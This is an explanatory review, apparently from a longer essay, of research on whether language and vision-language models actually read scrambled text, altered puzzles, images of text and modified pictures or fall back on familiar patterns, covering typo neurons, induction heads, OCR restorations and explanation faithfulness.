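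A sentence full of underscores is unlike most text the models saw in training, but this doesn't seem to be a serious problem. Any confusion it caused should have lowered the scores, and they barely moved.

A more serious limitation is that Llama models process text from left to right, so a word's activation cannot depend on the words after it. In the researchers' example, the scrambled "relationship" comes just before "with the dictator", which cannot affect its score. A model asked to correct the sentence would have processed all of it before writing the first word, as GPT-4 did in Cao and colleagues' experiment. The scores therefore measure how far the model has identified a word when it reaches it, and the model may identify the word more fully later.

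Cosine similarity is also an indirect measure. A score of 0.5 means little unless we know how similar two unrelated words would be at the same layer. Both activations can also carry information from the context, so removing the same surrounding words from the correctly spelled and scrambled versions may change both activations in similar ways and leave the score unchanged.

Wang and colleagues checked the score against the models' predictions by testing whether, of two versions of a word, the one with the lower score also led to next-token probabilities further from those that followed the correct spelling. It nearly always did when the two versions differed most in scrambling. But that comparison is between a fully scrambled word and the correct spelling, which matches itself exactly on both measures, so almost no other result was possible. Agreement was weaker for smaller differences, which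 include the more informative comparisons between two scrambled versions.

Kaplan and colleagues got a similar result with a different measure, which supports the idea that context adds little for words like these. Tsuji and colleagues, however, argue that models use context to repair typing errors. They gave Gemma, Llama and Qwen models definitions such as "a young swan", where the answer is "cygnet", and then inserted random characters to get "a youneg s5wan". They looked for neurons, the individual units of the small network in each layer, that responded more strongly to the typing errors than to correct text or to correct words split into as many pieces. Many of these "typo neurons" were in the middle layers, which earlier research had linked to the use of wider context.

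The researchers inferred the role of context from where the neurons were, but did not test it by removing the context. They did switch off the typo neurons in Google's Gemma 2 models, and the table shows the share of correct answers before and after.

| Gemma 2 model | Correct spelling | One misspelled word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 1.00 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.73 |
| 9 billion | 1.00 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.90 |
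| 27 billion | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.91 |

Switching off the typo neurons reduced each model's accuracy on correctly spelled definitions by at least as much as on misspelled ones. Switching off random neurons changed the results by up to three percentage points. The typo neurons seem to matter for processing text in general, as Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment provides little evidence that they specifically repair spelling. A model might also infer "cygnet" from "swan" without working out that "youneg" means "young".

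### Words that only context can separate

A reader who ignores the order of a word's inner letters can distinguish "form" and "from", or "except" and "expect", only by context. Sperduti and Moreo asked how often such pairs occur and whether context is enough to tell them apart.

They counted 1,372 of these words among the roughly 1.1 million different words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. That is 0.12% of the vocabulary, and they conclude that the problem is rare. It is less rare in running text, because some of these words are very common. Multiplying the number of words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences, or one in forty of the corpus's roughly 100 million words. If the first and last letters can move too, the same calculation gives more than a third of all the words in the corpus.

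To test whether context alone could identify the word, they used BERT, an older Google model that fills in a blank from the words on both sides. They replaced each ambiguous word with a blank and compared BERT's scores for the candidate words. The right word scored highest 96.6% of the time when only the inner letters could move and 97.0% when all of them could.

This shows that English sentences usually contain enough information to separate such words, but not that a model reading scrambled text would use that information, because the rest of each sentence was spelled correctly and BERT never saw the scrambled word. Some of the success may also come from how common the words are. A program that always chose "from" over "form" would usually be right. In two of its mistakes, BERT chose the more common word, picking "from" where the text had "form" and "could" in a sentence about an ash "cloud".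 With the less common pair "spectre" and "sceptre", it was right only 39% of the time.

Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia. The first learned from ordinary text, the second from text with the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order, so that "embedding" was always "ebddeimng", and the third from text with all the letters of longer words in alphabetical order. Their average scores on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, were 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694 respectively. With four times as much training, the second model rose to 0.709, while the third stayed at 0.694.

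So a model can learn nearly as much from text in which the order of the letters is gone. Since "embedding" always turned into the same string, these models could learn that string as they would any other word, without learning to unscramble it. Sperduti and Moreo say this has nothing to do with how people read jumbled letters. Their result mainly confirms that a model needs little information about spelling when each word has its own consistent form.

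### Copying the words or the meaning

A reader can recognise a word without reproducing it exactly. Many psychologists think that people read by two routes, one that converts letters into sounds and another that goes straight from the written word to its meaning. Some brain injuries damage the first route and spare the second, a condition called deep dyslexia. One patient read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He must have got at least part of the meaning of "canary" from the print to say "parrot".

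Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, propose that language models have two comparable routes for copying text. Suppose that "waxwing" is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and that "w" comes up again later. Some attention heads, called token induction heads, find the token that followed "w" the first time and make "ax" more likely. Others, called concept induction heads, attend to the end of the earlier word, where the model has reassembled it, and make the whole word more likely. The researchers identified both kinds by transferring each head's output from one text to another and measuring which tokens became more likely.

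They then switched off each group of heads in four models and had the models copy, translate, or find synonyms and antonyms for words in a list. Switching off the token heads in Llama 2 ruined its ability to copy nonsense but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Switching off the concept heads had the opposite effect. Llama 2 could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, since either route is enough. Two of the other models showed a less clear separation. Pythia, which had far less training, also got worse at translation without its token heads, and OLMo 2 also got worse at copying nonsense without its concept heads.

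Another experiment shows that the concept heads carry a word's meaning without its language. The researchers took the heads' output while Llama 2 was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child".

Feucht and colleagues also claim that models without their token heads paraphrase text that they would otherwise copy word for word. In their main example, Llama 2 had to repeat a literary sentence. With 32 token heads switched off, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and left out "not without pleasure". Llama 3 rewrote a short piece of code more compactly without changing what it did.

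The researchers give a handful of examples and don't report how often paraphrase occurs. They chose to switch off 32 heads because that number produced the effect without stopping the copying altogether. The meaning also changed in some cases. OLMo 2 wrote that the narrator reread the poet's lines instead of his own comments on them, and Pythia wrote a different statement about the comments. Pythia copied more faithfully when the researchers switched off only 16 heads. The examples support the claim that Llama models can lose the exact wording of a text and keep most of its meaning, but they don't establish a general rule.

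The altered sentences resemble the miscues that Goodman took as evidence of guessing, such as "pony" for "horse". But Llama 2 made its substitutions with every token of the sentence available to it, and without the damage it copied the sentence exactly. Likely wording may still have played some part, since "comments on" is a more usual phrase than "comments to". Most of the content came from the text, though, and the damaged model had lost a means of reproducing it exactly. We therefore can't tell from a miscue that preserves the meaning whether the reader guessed the word or understood it and then reworded it.

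## Do models overlook words that break a familiar pattern?

A misspelled word gives a model weak evidence of the intended word, so the model can reasonably rely partly on context. That reason doesn't apply to correctly spelled text, because the model receives the exact tokens. The strongest text-only evidence that models guess comes from cases where one word or number changes the right answer and the model still gives the usual one.

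### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

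Each meeting either leaves the difference between the numbers of any two colours unchanged or changes it by 3. For one colour to take over, the other two must both fall to zero, so the difference between them must start as a multiple of 3. In the original puzzle the differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the same number as yellow. Each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon, so the answer is yes.

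OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 75% of the original puzzles but only 20% of the easier versions. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had smaller drops. OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of the originals and 74% of the easier versions.

The researchers gave 64 of the edited puzzles a new setting to check whether the models could solve such easy problems at all. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet, with equal numbers of Spurs and Arsenal fans. All nine models did better with the new setting. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and o3's from 75% to 80%. So resemblance to the famous puzzle caused some of the errors, but GPT-4o still missed almost half of the puzzles in the new setting.

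*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of newer models with 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models averaged 85% on the real riddles and 51% on the altered ones. A group of 100 people scored 51% on the real riddles and 81% on the altered ones.

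The comparison with people is not quite fair. Each person answered three riddles of each kind in random order and could discover that some had no trick, while the models received each riddle separately. The question "How is this possible?" also suggests a trick. But Fascendini and colleagues have better evidence that memory matters. They gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. A general tendency to expect tricks would not easily explain this.

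| Test | Model | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malek and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75% | 20% |
| | o1 | 87% | 60% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% |
| | o3 | 88% | 74% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 30% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 91% | 44% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 91% |

The effect has nearly disappeared in one of the 2026 models and remains large in the other two. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used an extended thinking mode, though they disabled it only for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and left the others on default settings. Their results therefore don't show how GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would do with extended thinking.

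The two halves of the table also can't be combined into a trend, because the size of the effect depends heavily on the puzzles. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) altered 158 text problems in Chinese, most of them at elementary-school level. One original problem asks when two cars that start 300 km apart will meet. In the altered version, the cars drive in opposite directions and never meet. With these changes, o1's score fell from 86% to 30%, twice its drop on the puzzles of Malek and colleagues.

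Extended thinking does not reliably help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 27% of Yan and colleagues' altered problems without it and 25% with it. Results for newer models are more encouraging on one puzzle in *GIM* (2026), a version of the wolf, goat and cabbage problem with weights and a dove that provides lift. Four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.80 out of 1 on it at their highest thinking levels, counting partial credit. But that is only one puzzle, and none of these tests covers models released after June 2026.

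### Decoding unlikely text

A model can memorise the stock answer to a famous puzzle, but models also drift towards likely text when there is no stock answer. McCoy and colleagues showed this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). One task was to decode shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The correct decoding of one message was "I will not give up even for a monument", but GPT-4 ended it with "moment".

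The code rules out this answer because rot-13, the cipher that moves each letter 13 places, turns "monument" into "zbahzrag" and "moment" into "zbzrag", which is two letters shorter. Some of GPT-4's other answers bore little resemblance to the message, and these were often well-known sayings, such as "We are what we repeatedly do."

*Embers of Autoregression* explains the errors in terms of the prior and the likelihood. If a model has not learned a task well, it is less certain which output is correct for a given input, so the prior counts for more. Giving the likely answer may then be reasonable, as it is when reading blurred print. These errors are therefore weaker evidence that models neglect the input than errors on altered puzzles, where the input is easy to use.

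If this explanation is right, models that decode better should be less biased toward likely text. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that strong models decode ciphers much better when the prompt makes them write out their steps, for example by decoding one letter at a time. Reasoning models write out steps like these without such a prompt, so they are a natural way to test the explanation.

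*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) compared o1 with five other models on four tasks: shift ciphers, Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists of words. All six models were more accurate when the correct output was likely text, but o1's accuracy depended less than earlier models' on whether the task was common. OpenAI has since released several more reasoning models, so these results are evidence only about the first generation.

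### Questions with a false detail

People also overlook words that break a pattern. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. A person can recognise the name "Moses" and still make the mistake if she doesn't check it against the story.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested early models with similar questions. One question was about the architect of the Sagrada Familia but gave the wrong location for the church. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudi", the researchers reset it and asked where the church was, to check that it could give the correct location. GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, answered 72% of these questions as if the false detail were correct.

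*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) ran a related test on much newer models, using questions that contained false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models were 2–11% more accurate than other models but left 26–42% of the false assumptions unchallenged. Their answers also depended on how strongly the question stated the assumption. These results can't be compared directly with the 72%, because a model may accept a false assumption when it lacks the relevant knowledge or tends to agree with the user, as well as when it overlooks the wording.

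Accepting a question's assumptions can also be a sensible policy. *Don't \`Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested several ways to make models better at rejecting false assumptions. Every method made the models worse at answering sound questions, mainly because the fact-checking step often rejected assumptions it could not verify. Overall accuracy fell on a realistic mix of sound and faulty questions. A model that answers the Moses question with "two" may be following a policy that works well on most questions.

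In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the term "semantic illusion" more broadly, for any confident error that disappears under some rewording of the question or change of settings. The question need not contain a false detail, so their error rates measure something different from the Moses effect.

### Overlooked, outweighed or corrected?

A model's answer may fail to reflect an altered word for at least three reasons. The model may not have detected the word. It may have detected the word but given more weight to the familiar pattern. Or it may have treated the word as the user's mistake and answered the question the user seemed to intend, which would often be helpful in an ordinary conversation.

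*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured separately whether models noticed an altered condition and whether they followed it. One of its puzzles changes Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding problem by making the rabbits "permanently infertile", so the population stays the same. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and worked out the familiar growing sequence.

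The researchers had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and judge whether they reflected the conditions of the altered puzzle. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with a thinking mode that users can switch off:

| Qwen3-32B on 80 altered puzzles | Noticed the altered condition | Correct answers among those that noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 96% | 38% |
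| Thinking off | 84% | 74% |

So at least in this model, few of the errors occurred because it missed the change. However, the 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, and the size of the effect varies between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well with thinking on and off.

A model seems to move closer to the familiar solution as it writes. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's solution with reference solutions to the original problem and the altered one. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original problem's solution grew as the reasoning went on. When they cut Qwen3-32B's thinking short, its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on altered competition mathematics problems but fell from 73% to 29% on the original problems.

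*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measures how much weight a model gives to a decisive detail. The detail in this case is implied by the user's goal. The user needs a car cleaned, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the question is whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The researchers made seven models answer immediately and calculated a score:

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

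A positive score favours walking. Researchers varied the distance to the car wash and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the distance is short. The car-wash curve had the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but was lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. The two curves would have coincided if the models had ignored the goal, and the car-wash curve would have been flat and below zero if the goal alone had determined the answer. If the scores use natural logarithms, a shift of 2.0 reduces the odds of walking by a factor of about seven. Six of the seven models still chose to walk to the car wash at 100 metres.

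This result fits the view that models register the goal but give it too little weight. They may register it fairly crudely, though. "Car wash" often occurs with driving, which could lower the curve even if the model did not infer that the car must make the trip. Changing the goal's wording also had small and inconsistent effects, while changing the distance moved every model towards driving.

There is direct evidence that models sometimes mistake a deliberate change for an error. One of Jang and colleagues' puzzles stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a reasoning model dismissed the statement as a typo. To find out how often this explains models' wrong answers, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problem was correct and that they should follow its literal meaning. On the altered problems, o1's score rose from 30% to 41%, and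 the average loss across all models shrank from 52 to 47 points.

Models treating the altered word as a mistake therefore seems to explain only a small part of the effect, but the test isn't conclusive. An instruction to be literal may help by giving the altered word more weight, even if the model never treated it as a mistake. A model may also discount the guarantee, as the other model discounted the statement about the Tower of Hanoi. Jang and colleagues tried similar hints on Qwen3-32B, and its accuracy on the altered competition problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%.

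A model can also use the altered detail and still follow the familiar solution. When o1 answered the edited chameleon puzzle, it calculated a remainder that is correct for the new count of 15 purple chameleons but not for the original 13, so it had used the change. It then repeated the kind of argument that solves the original puzzle. That kind of argument can prove that an outcome is impossible but not that one is possible, so o1 reached the correct "yes" without a valid reason. Malek and colleagues found material from the original puzzles in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and six of those had the right final answer.

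*Beyond Memorization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using puzzles about what different people know. Newer models seem to solve these puzzles by reducing them to familiar problem structures, and the paper argues that the usual contrast between memorisation and reasoning is too coarse to describe this.

As in any cue conflict test, output errors can't show where in the model the altered word lost its influence. Written reasoning can't show this either, because it is also output and can include a condition that has no effect on the model's answer.

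We could also ask the model to quote the altered sentence. If it wrote "temporarily infertile", that would suggest it had lost the wording it was given. A correct quotation would be less informative, partly because the request draws attention to the sentence. Feucht and colleagues also found that Llama 2 has separate attention heads for copying tokens and for carrying their meaning. A model might therefore quote "permanently infertile" exactly and still not use its meaning to solve the puzzle.

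## Do models that read images of text see the letters or guess them?

A vision-language model has to identify the words on a photographed page from their appearance, much as a person does. Its vision encoder turns the picture into vectors called vision tokens, and its decoder, a language model, writes out the text. If the letters are small or blurred, the decoder can fill the gaps with likely text, which its training has made it very good at doing.

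Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which turn pictures of text into typed text, recognise characters line by line and have little or no knowledge of which words are likely. This makes them a useful comparison for vision-language models. If a vision-language model does much worse than a traditional program when the text stops making sense, the model was probably relying on meaning to read the text.

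### Pages that make no sense

DeepSeek-OCR might be expected to guess because the Chinese company DeepSeek designed it to represent a page with very few vision tokens. The company's report, *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), claims that the model can recover more than ten text tokens from each vision token. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much this ability depends on knowledge of language. They rendered the text of 112 English pages as clean images and had the model transcribe them in its Tiny, Small and Base modes, which use progressively more vision tokens.

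They then altered the text. In one version they replaced key words with absurd ones, such as "breadboxed" for "published". In others they picked a tenth of the words and either swapped two letters in each or shuffled all the letters. The last version was random strings of two to ten upper- and lower-case letters. The table shows average precision, the percentage of the output that was correct.

| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
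|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Absurd replacements | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random strings | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

Absurd words lowered the Tiny mode's score by 11 points and the Base mode's by less than one. The weighing formula predicts this difference, since expectations should count for more when the visual evidence is weaker.

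One of the swapped words was "ayreadl", which the model transcribed as "already". Five of the seven letters are in their usual places and the word before it is "has", so even before seeing the print, a reader would find "already" very likely and "ayreadl" almost impossible. On a sharp image, the tail of the "y" and the height of the "l" should be enough to show that the word is "ayreadl". On a coarse image they may not be, and "already" would then be a reasonable answer. The averages are more informative than this example. If precision counts whole words, a model that got every altered word wrong and read the rest as before would lose about ten points. The Tiny mode lost 9.9 points. The Base mode, which had far more visual detail, lost 4.2, which suggests that it still got about two in five of the altered words wrong.

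The model's 88% accuracy must depend partly on the print, because no model could guess a page of 600 tokens without seeing it. Liang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the random strings that most of the model's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination". Counting whole words also understates how many letters the model reads correctly in random strings. A model that identifies each letter correctly 76% of the time will get only about 19% of six-letter strings completely right. The model misread "qUtjpy" as "u'qtippy", but kept most of the letters. In the Tiny mode, it may read most of the print and use its knowledge of words to work out the rest, much like Bever's reader of "txe dxg xarked loxxly".

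The model does guess when the image becomes too crowded. Liang and colleagues rendered increasingly long passages of a story, each as a single image, and had the model transcribe them in Base mode. At 2,500 tokens the transcription was almost perfect. At 3,000 the model invented part of the opening sentence, and at 3,500 it repeated "The first time in the past" over and over.

PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional program, lost only 4.9 points on the random strings, falling from 94.4% to 89.5%, while the vision-language models lost between 17 and 68 points. But PaddleOCR-v5 was the only traditional program that worked properly. The other, MinerU, wrongly treated each page as a single block and scored below 10% even on ordinary text. MonkeyOCR-3B, a vision-language model, fell from 97.4% to 80.0%, so a language decoder does not by itself make a model as dependent on likely text as the models with larger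 losses were.

### Misspellings in clear print

A fair cue conflict test needs print that an unbiased reader could read correctly. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean but kept all the text legible. They ran 15 systems on the pages and measured what share of the errors on scrambled English words restored the original word.

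The traditional programs Tesseract and docTR never made restorations. Restorations made up 24% of the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 59% of those of olmOCR-2-7B, a vision-language model specialised for documents. None of the errors of Google's Gemini-3-Flash were restorations, even though it is a general-purpose vision-language model.

These are percentages of errors, and errors were rare. Lee and colleagues sometimes describe them as percentages of all altered words, but the error rates they report are too low for that. olmOCR-2-7B got 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored only about 3% of all scrambled words. DeepSeek-OCR-2, a successor to the model in the previous experiment, got 6% wrong. When the print is clear, these models nearly always transcribe a misspelled word as printed.

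Scrambled words also made Qwen3-VL-4B misread more of the intact words on the same page, raising its error rate on those words from 0.4% to 2.9%. The model may use context even for clearly legible words, or a few odd strings may disrupt the decoder more generally.

Lee and colleagues then asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read a single highlighted word on each page. It restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, and none with eight or more. Scrambling a four-letter word while keeping its first and last letters only swaps the middle two, so the print gives weaker evidence against the original word. The model also attended more to scrambled words than to correct ones, and the researchers infer that it detected the misspellings but did not use that information. However, that average covers all the scrambled words, of which the model restored only 4.9%. In the quarter of cases that included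 nearly all the restorations, the model attended to the word slightly less than in the other cases.

They also found that the model restored the original word when the final layer's representation of the altered word stayed close to that of the original. This is nearly true by definition, because the model computes its output from the final layer.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) examined transcriptions of historical Uruguayan documents, in which Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" (for "abejas", bees) but left "permamentes" (for "permanentes") unchanged. The prompt for the general-purpose models asked only for the document's text and didn't mention misspellings. Some models may treat correcting spelling as part of the task, but a model that did so as a policy should correct spelling consistently.

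### Repair or unfamiliar spelling?

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional programs, Tesseract and Kraken, on Ancient Greek and Arabic. On scans of printed editions, neither type of system was consistently more accurate. Kraken, which was trained on similar editions, ranked or tied for first, while Tesseract did worse than most of the vision-language models.

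The two types separated when the researchers rendered altered text as page images. They measured the character error rate, the number of single-character changes needed to correct a transcription as a percentage of the characters on the page. Shuffling the order of the words raised the median rate by less than two points in every system. Shuffling the letters had a much larger effect:

| Rise in character error rate (points) | Greek | Arabic |
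|---|---|---|
| Five vision-language models | 12.6 to 42.5 | 10.6 to 26.2 |
| Two traditional programs | 2.8 to 6.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

So the models depended heavily on the normal spelling of words and hardly at all on word order, the opposite of what Goodman's skilled reader would do.

The natural interpretation is that the models repaired nonsense into likely words, but Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that they may simply be more sensitive to unfamiliar letter sequences. A vision encoder that has seen mostly real words may represent common groups of letters better than rare ones. A decoder that writes a common word as one token has to write a random string as several, and each of them can go wrong. Both problems can arise without the model predicting a particular word. In the harshest version of the test, the researchers moved letters between the words of a sentence, often leaving no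 recognisable word to restore.

Lee and colleagues' experiment with highlighted words supports this explanation. When they replaced a word with random letters, Qwen3-VL-4B never restored the original word, but it copied the random string exactly only 76% of the time, compared with 96% for normal words. Most of its mistakes were within two characters of the printed string. They look like copying errors, because a guess at a likely word would usually be further off.

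If tokens are part of the problem, models without them should do better. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that models that process bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, beat token-based models on OCRBench, a set of OCR tests. This result is only suggestive, because OCRBench includes handwriting and other material as well as meaningless text.

### How much the image contributes

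To find out whether errors came from the image or from expectation, Karamolegkou and colleagues ran three models over their own transcriptions twice, once with the image and once without it. They calculated each token's image gain:

image gain = log P(token | image, prompt, text so far) − log P(token | prompt, text so far)

Suppose a model gives "horse" a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.4 without it. The image doubles the probability, so the gain is 0.69 in natural logarithms. If the probability without the image were 0.008, the gain would be 4.6. A gain of zero means that the model is just as likely to write the word without the image.

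The gain can never exceed the token's surprisal without the image, so a predictable token has a low gain even if the model reads every letter. Low gain on a correct word is therefore poor evidence of guessing. Wrong words are better evidence, because the print should make them less likely. If a wrong word has a gain near zero, the model already expected that word and the print did not make it less likely. If the gain is high, something in the image made the wrong word more likely, so the model misread the page.

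The researchers compared two kinds of error in Greek: small ones, such as a wrong accent, and the substitution of a different word. These are the median gains:

| Model | Small errors | Different word |
|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.40 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.30 | 1.97 |

olmOCR-2-7B's word substitutions look like guesses. Assuming natural logarithms, the image made a typical one only about 1.2 times as likely. For Qwen3-VL-8B the factor is about seven, so its fluent errors depended on the image and probably began as misreadings. A wrong word that fits the sentence is therefore not enough to show that a model guessed. The contrast between the models did not recur in Arabic, where word substitutions had a lower median gain than small errors in all three.

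Image gain is still an indirect measure of reading, because an image can make a word more likely by revealing the subject of the page, even if the model hasn't identified the word's letters. The researchers also measured image gain on ordinary scans, so it can't explain the errors on pages with shuffled letters.

If models gave the image too little weight, giving it more should reduce their errors. M3ID, an existing method for reducing errors of this kind, in effect adds a multiple of the image gain to each candidate token's score. On Greek it lowered the median character error rates of Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B by 1.1 and 1.7 points, but on Arabic it raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points. Underweighting the image may explain some of the Greek errors, but it doesn't seem to explain the errors in general.

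### The heads that carry the letters

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, looked for the parts of a model that transfer text from the image to the output. For each token that a model transcribed correctly, they found the position that each attention head weighted most. A head scored a hit if that position was a part of the image containing the token's characters. Nearly the same 20 heads scored highest on separate sets of pages.

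Switching off these heads did far more damage than switching off random heads in the same layers. In GLM-OCR, a specialised OCR model, the score for transcribing tables fell by 0.90 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.03 for random heads.

Many of these heads also copy typed text. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a general-purpose model, 13 of the top 20 heads for transcribing images of text were also among the top 20 for retrieving a passage from a long typed document. Switching off the 20 retrieval heads raised the model's error on images of text from 0.11 to 0.62, where 0 is a perfect transcription. The model therefore seems to transcribe a page partly by copying, as the token induction heads described by Feucht and colleagues copy typed text.

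To test whether the shared heads carry a character's identity, Huangfu and colleagues made 184 pairs of text images that differed in a single character. While the model processed one image, they replaced the information the heads took from that character's position with the information they took from the same position in the other image, leaving the attention weights unchanged. This shifted the model's scores towards the other character by 4.5 on average, multiplying the odds in its favour by almost 90. The same change in randomly chosen heads multiplied the odds by about two, and replacing information from unrelated parts of the image had almost no effect.

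This is good evidence of feature use, because the output moved towards the character the researchers inserted. But it never moved far enough for the model to write that character, so the shared heads are probably not the only route from the print to the output. The researchers also kept only pairs in which the model read both images correctly, so their results show how letters reach the output when reading succeeds, but not what happens in these heads when the model misreads "ayreadl" as "already".

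### Pictures with a changed detail

Models also answer from memory when the evidence in a picture isn't text. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with altered versions of familiar pictures, including an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, birds with a third leg, mammals with a fifth, and modified flags and game boards. Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the original pictures correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17% on the altered pictures overall and 2% on those of animals' legs. Across the altered pictures, 76% of their answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from the familiar version or pattern.

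Weak visual evidence may explain some of these failures. The models did worse on car logos than on shoe logos, which take up more of the picture. But resizing the images made little difference, while changing the context had a clear effect. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the image lowered accuracy by two to six points. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38% and cut the share of predicted answers to 35%, though it may also have made the objects easier to count.

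Vo and colleagues also trained a probe on the output of vision encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. They suggest that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model defaults to the usual number. Outsiders can't inspect the five models they tested, so they must have trained the probe on encoders from other models. The probe could also have learned to detect traces of the editing that added the leg.

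Newer models can still make these mistakes. *BaseRSI* (2026) reports results for two of the altered pictures. Recent closed models answered "two" in all 21 attempts to count the legs of a three-legged bird. With a five-legged wolf, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra answered "five" in all three attempts, and the other models answered "four" in all 18. Two pictures are too few to show how common these mistakes now are.

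Models do use pictures, however. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on ordinary questions about 540 images. The models answered between 40% and 69% correctly with the images and between 5% and 9% without them. The questions clearly required the image, but this test can't detect the kind of guessing that Vo and colleagues found. A model that recognises a bird and answers "two" from memory would also fail without the picture.

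## How can an experiment show that a model uses a feature?

Vo and colleagues' probe could read the number of an animal's legs from the output of vision encoders, but this didn't show whether a language model would use that number in its answer. Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model writes. An explanation that cites such information can therefore sound right but be wrong.

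Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement can't measure faithfulness, because people would need to know already how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the explanation.

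Plausible explanations may still be more faithful on average. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in explanations written by language models, but cautions that the sample was small. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation is unlikely to be perfectly faithful, because it simplifies the model and so must be wrong about some inputs. They recommend measuring faithfulness by degree.

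### The key to the cabinets

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so "The key to the cabinets" should continue with "is". A model could choose the verb by representing the number of "key". It could also match the verb to the nearest noun, which works when that noun has the same number as the subject but gives "are" here. The nearest-noun rule also uses grammatical number, but it is a form of guessing because it takes the number from a noun that usually matches the subject instead of from the subject itself.

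Models sometimes learn the nearest-noun rule. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to change the tense of sentences that fitted both rules. The networks tended to follow the nearest noun when tested on sentences where the rules give different verb forms, such as "My newt near the elephants ran".

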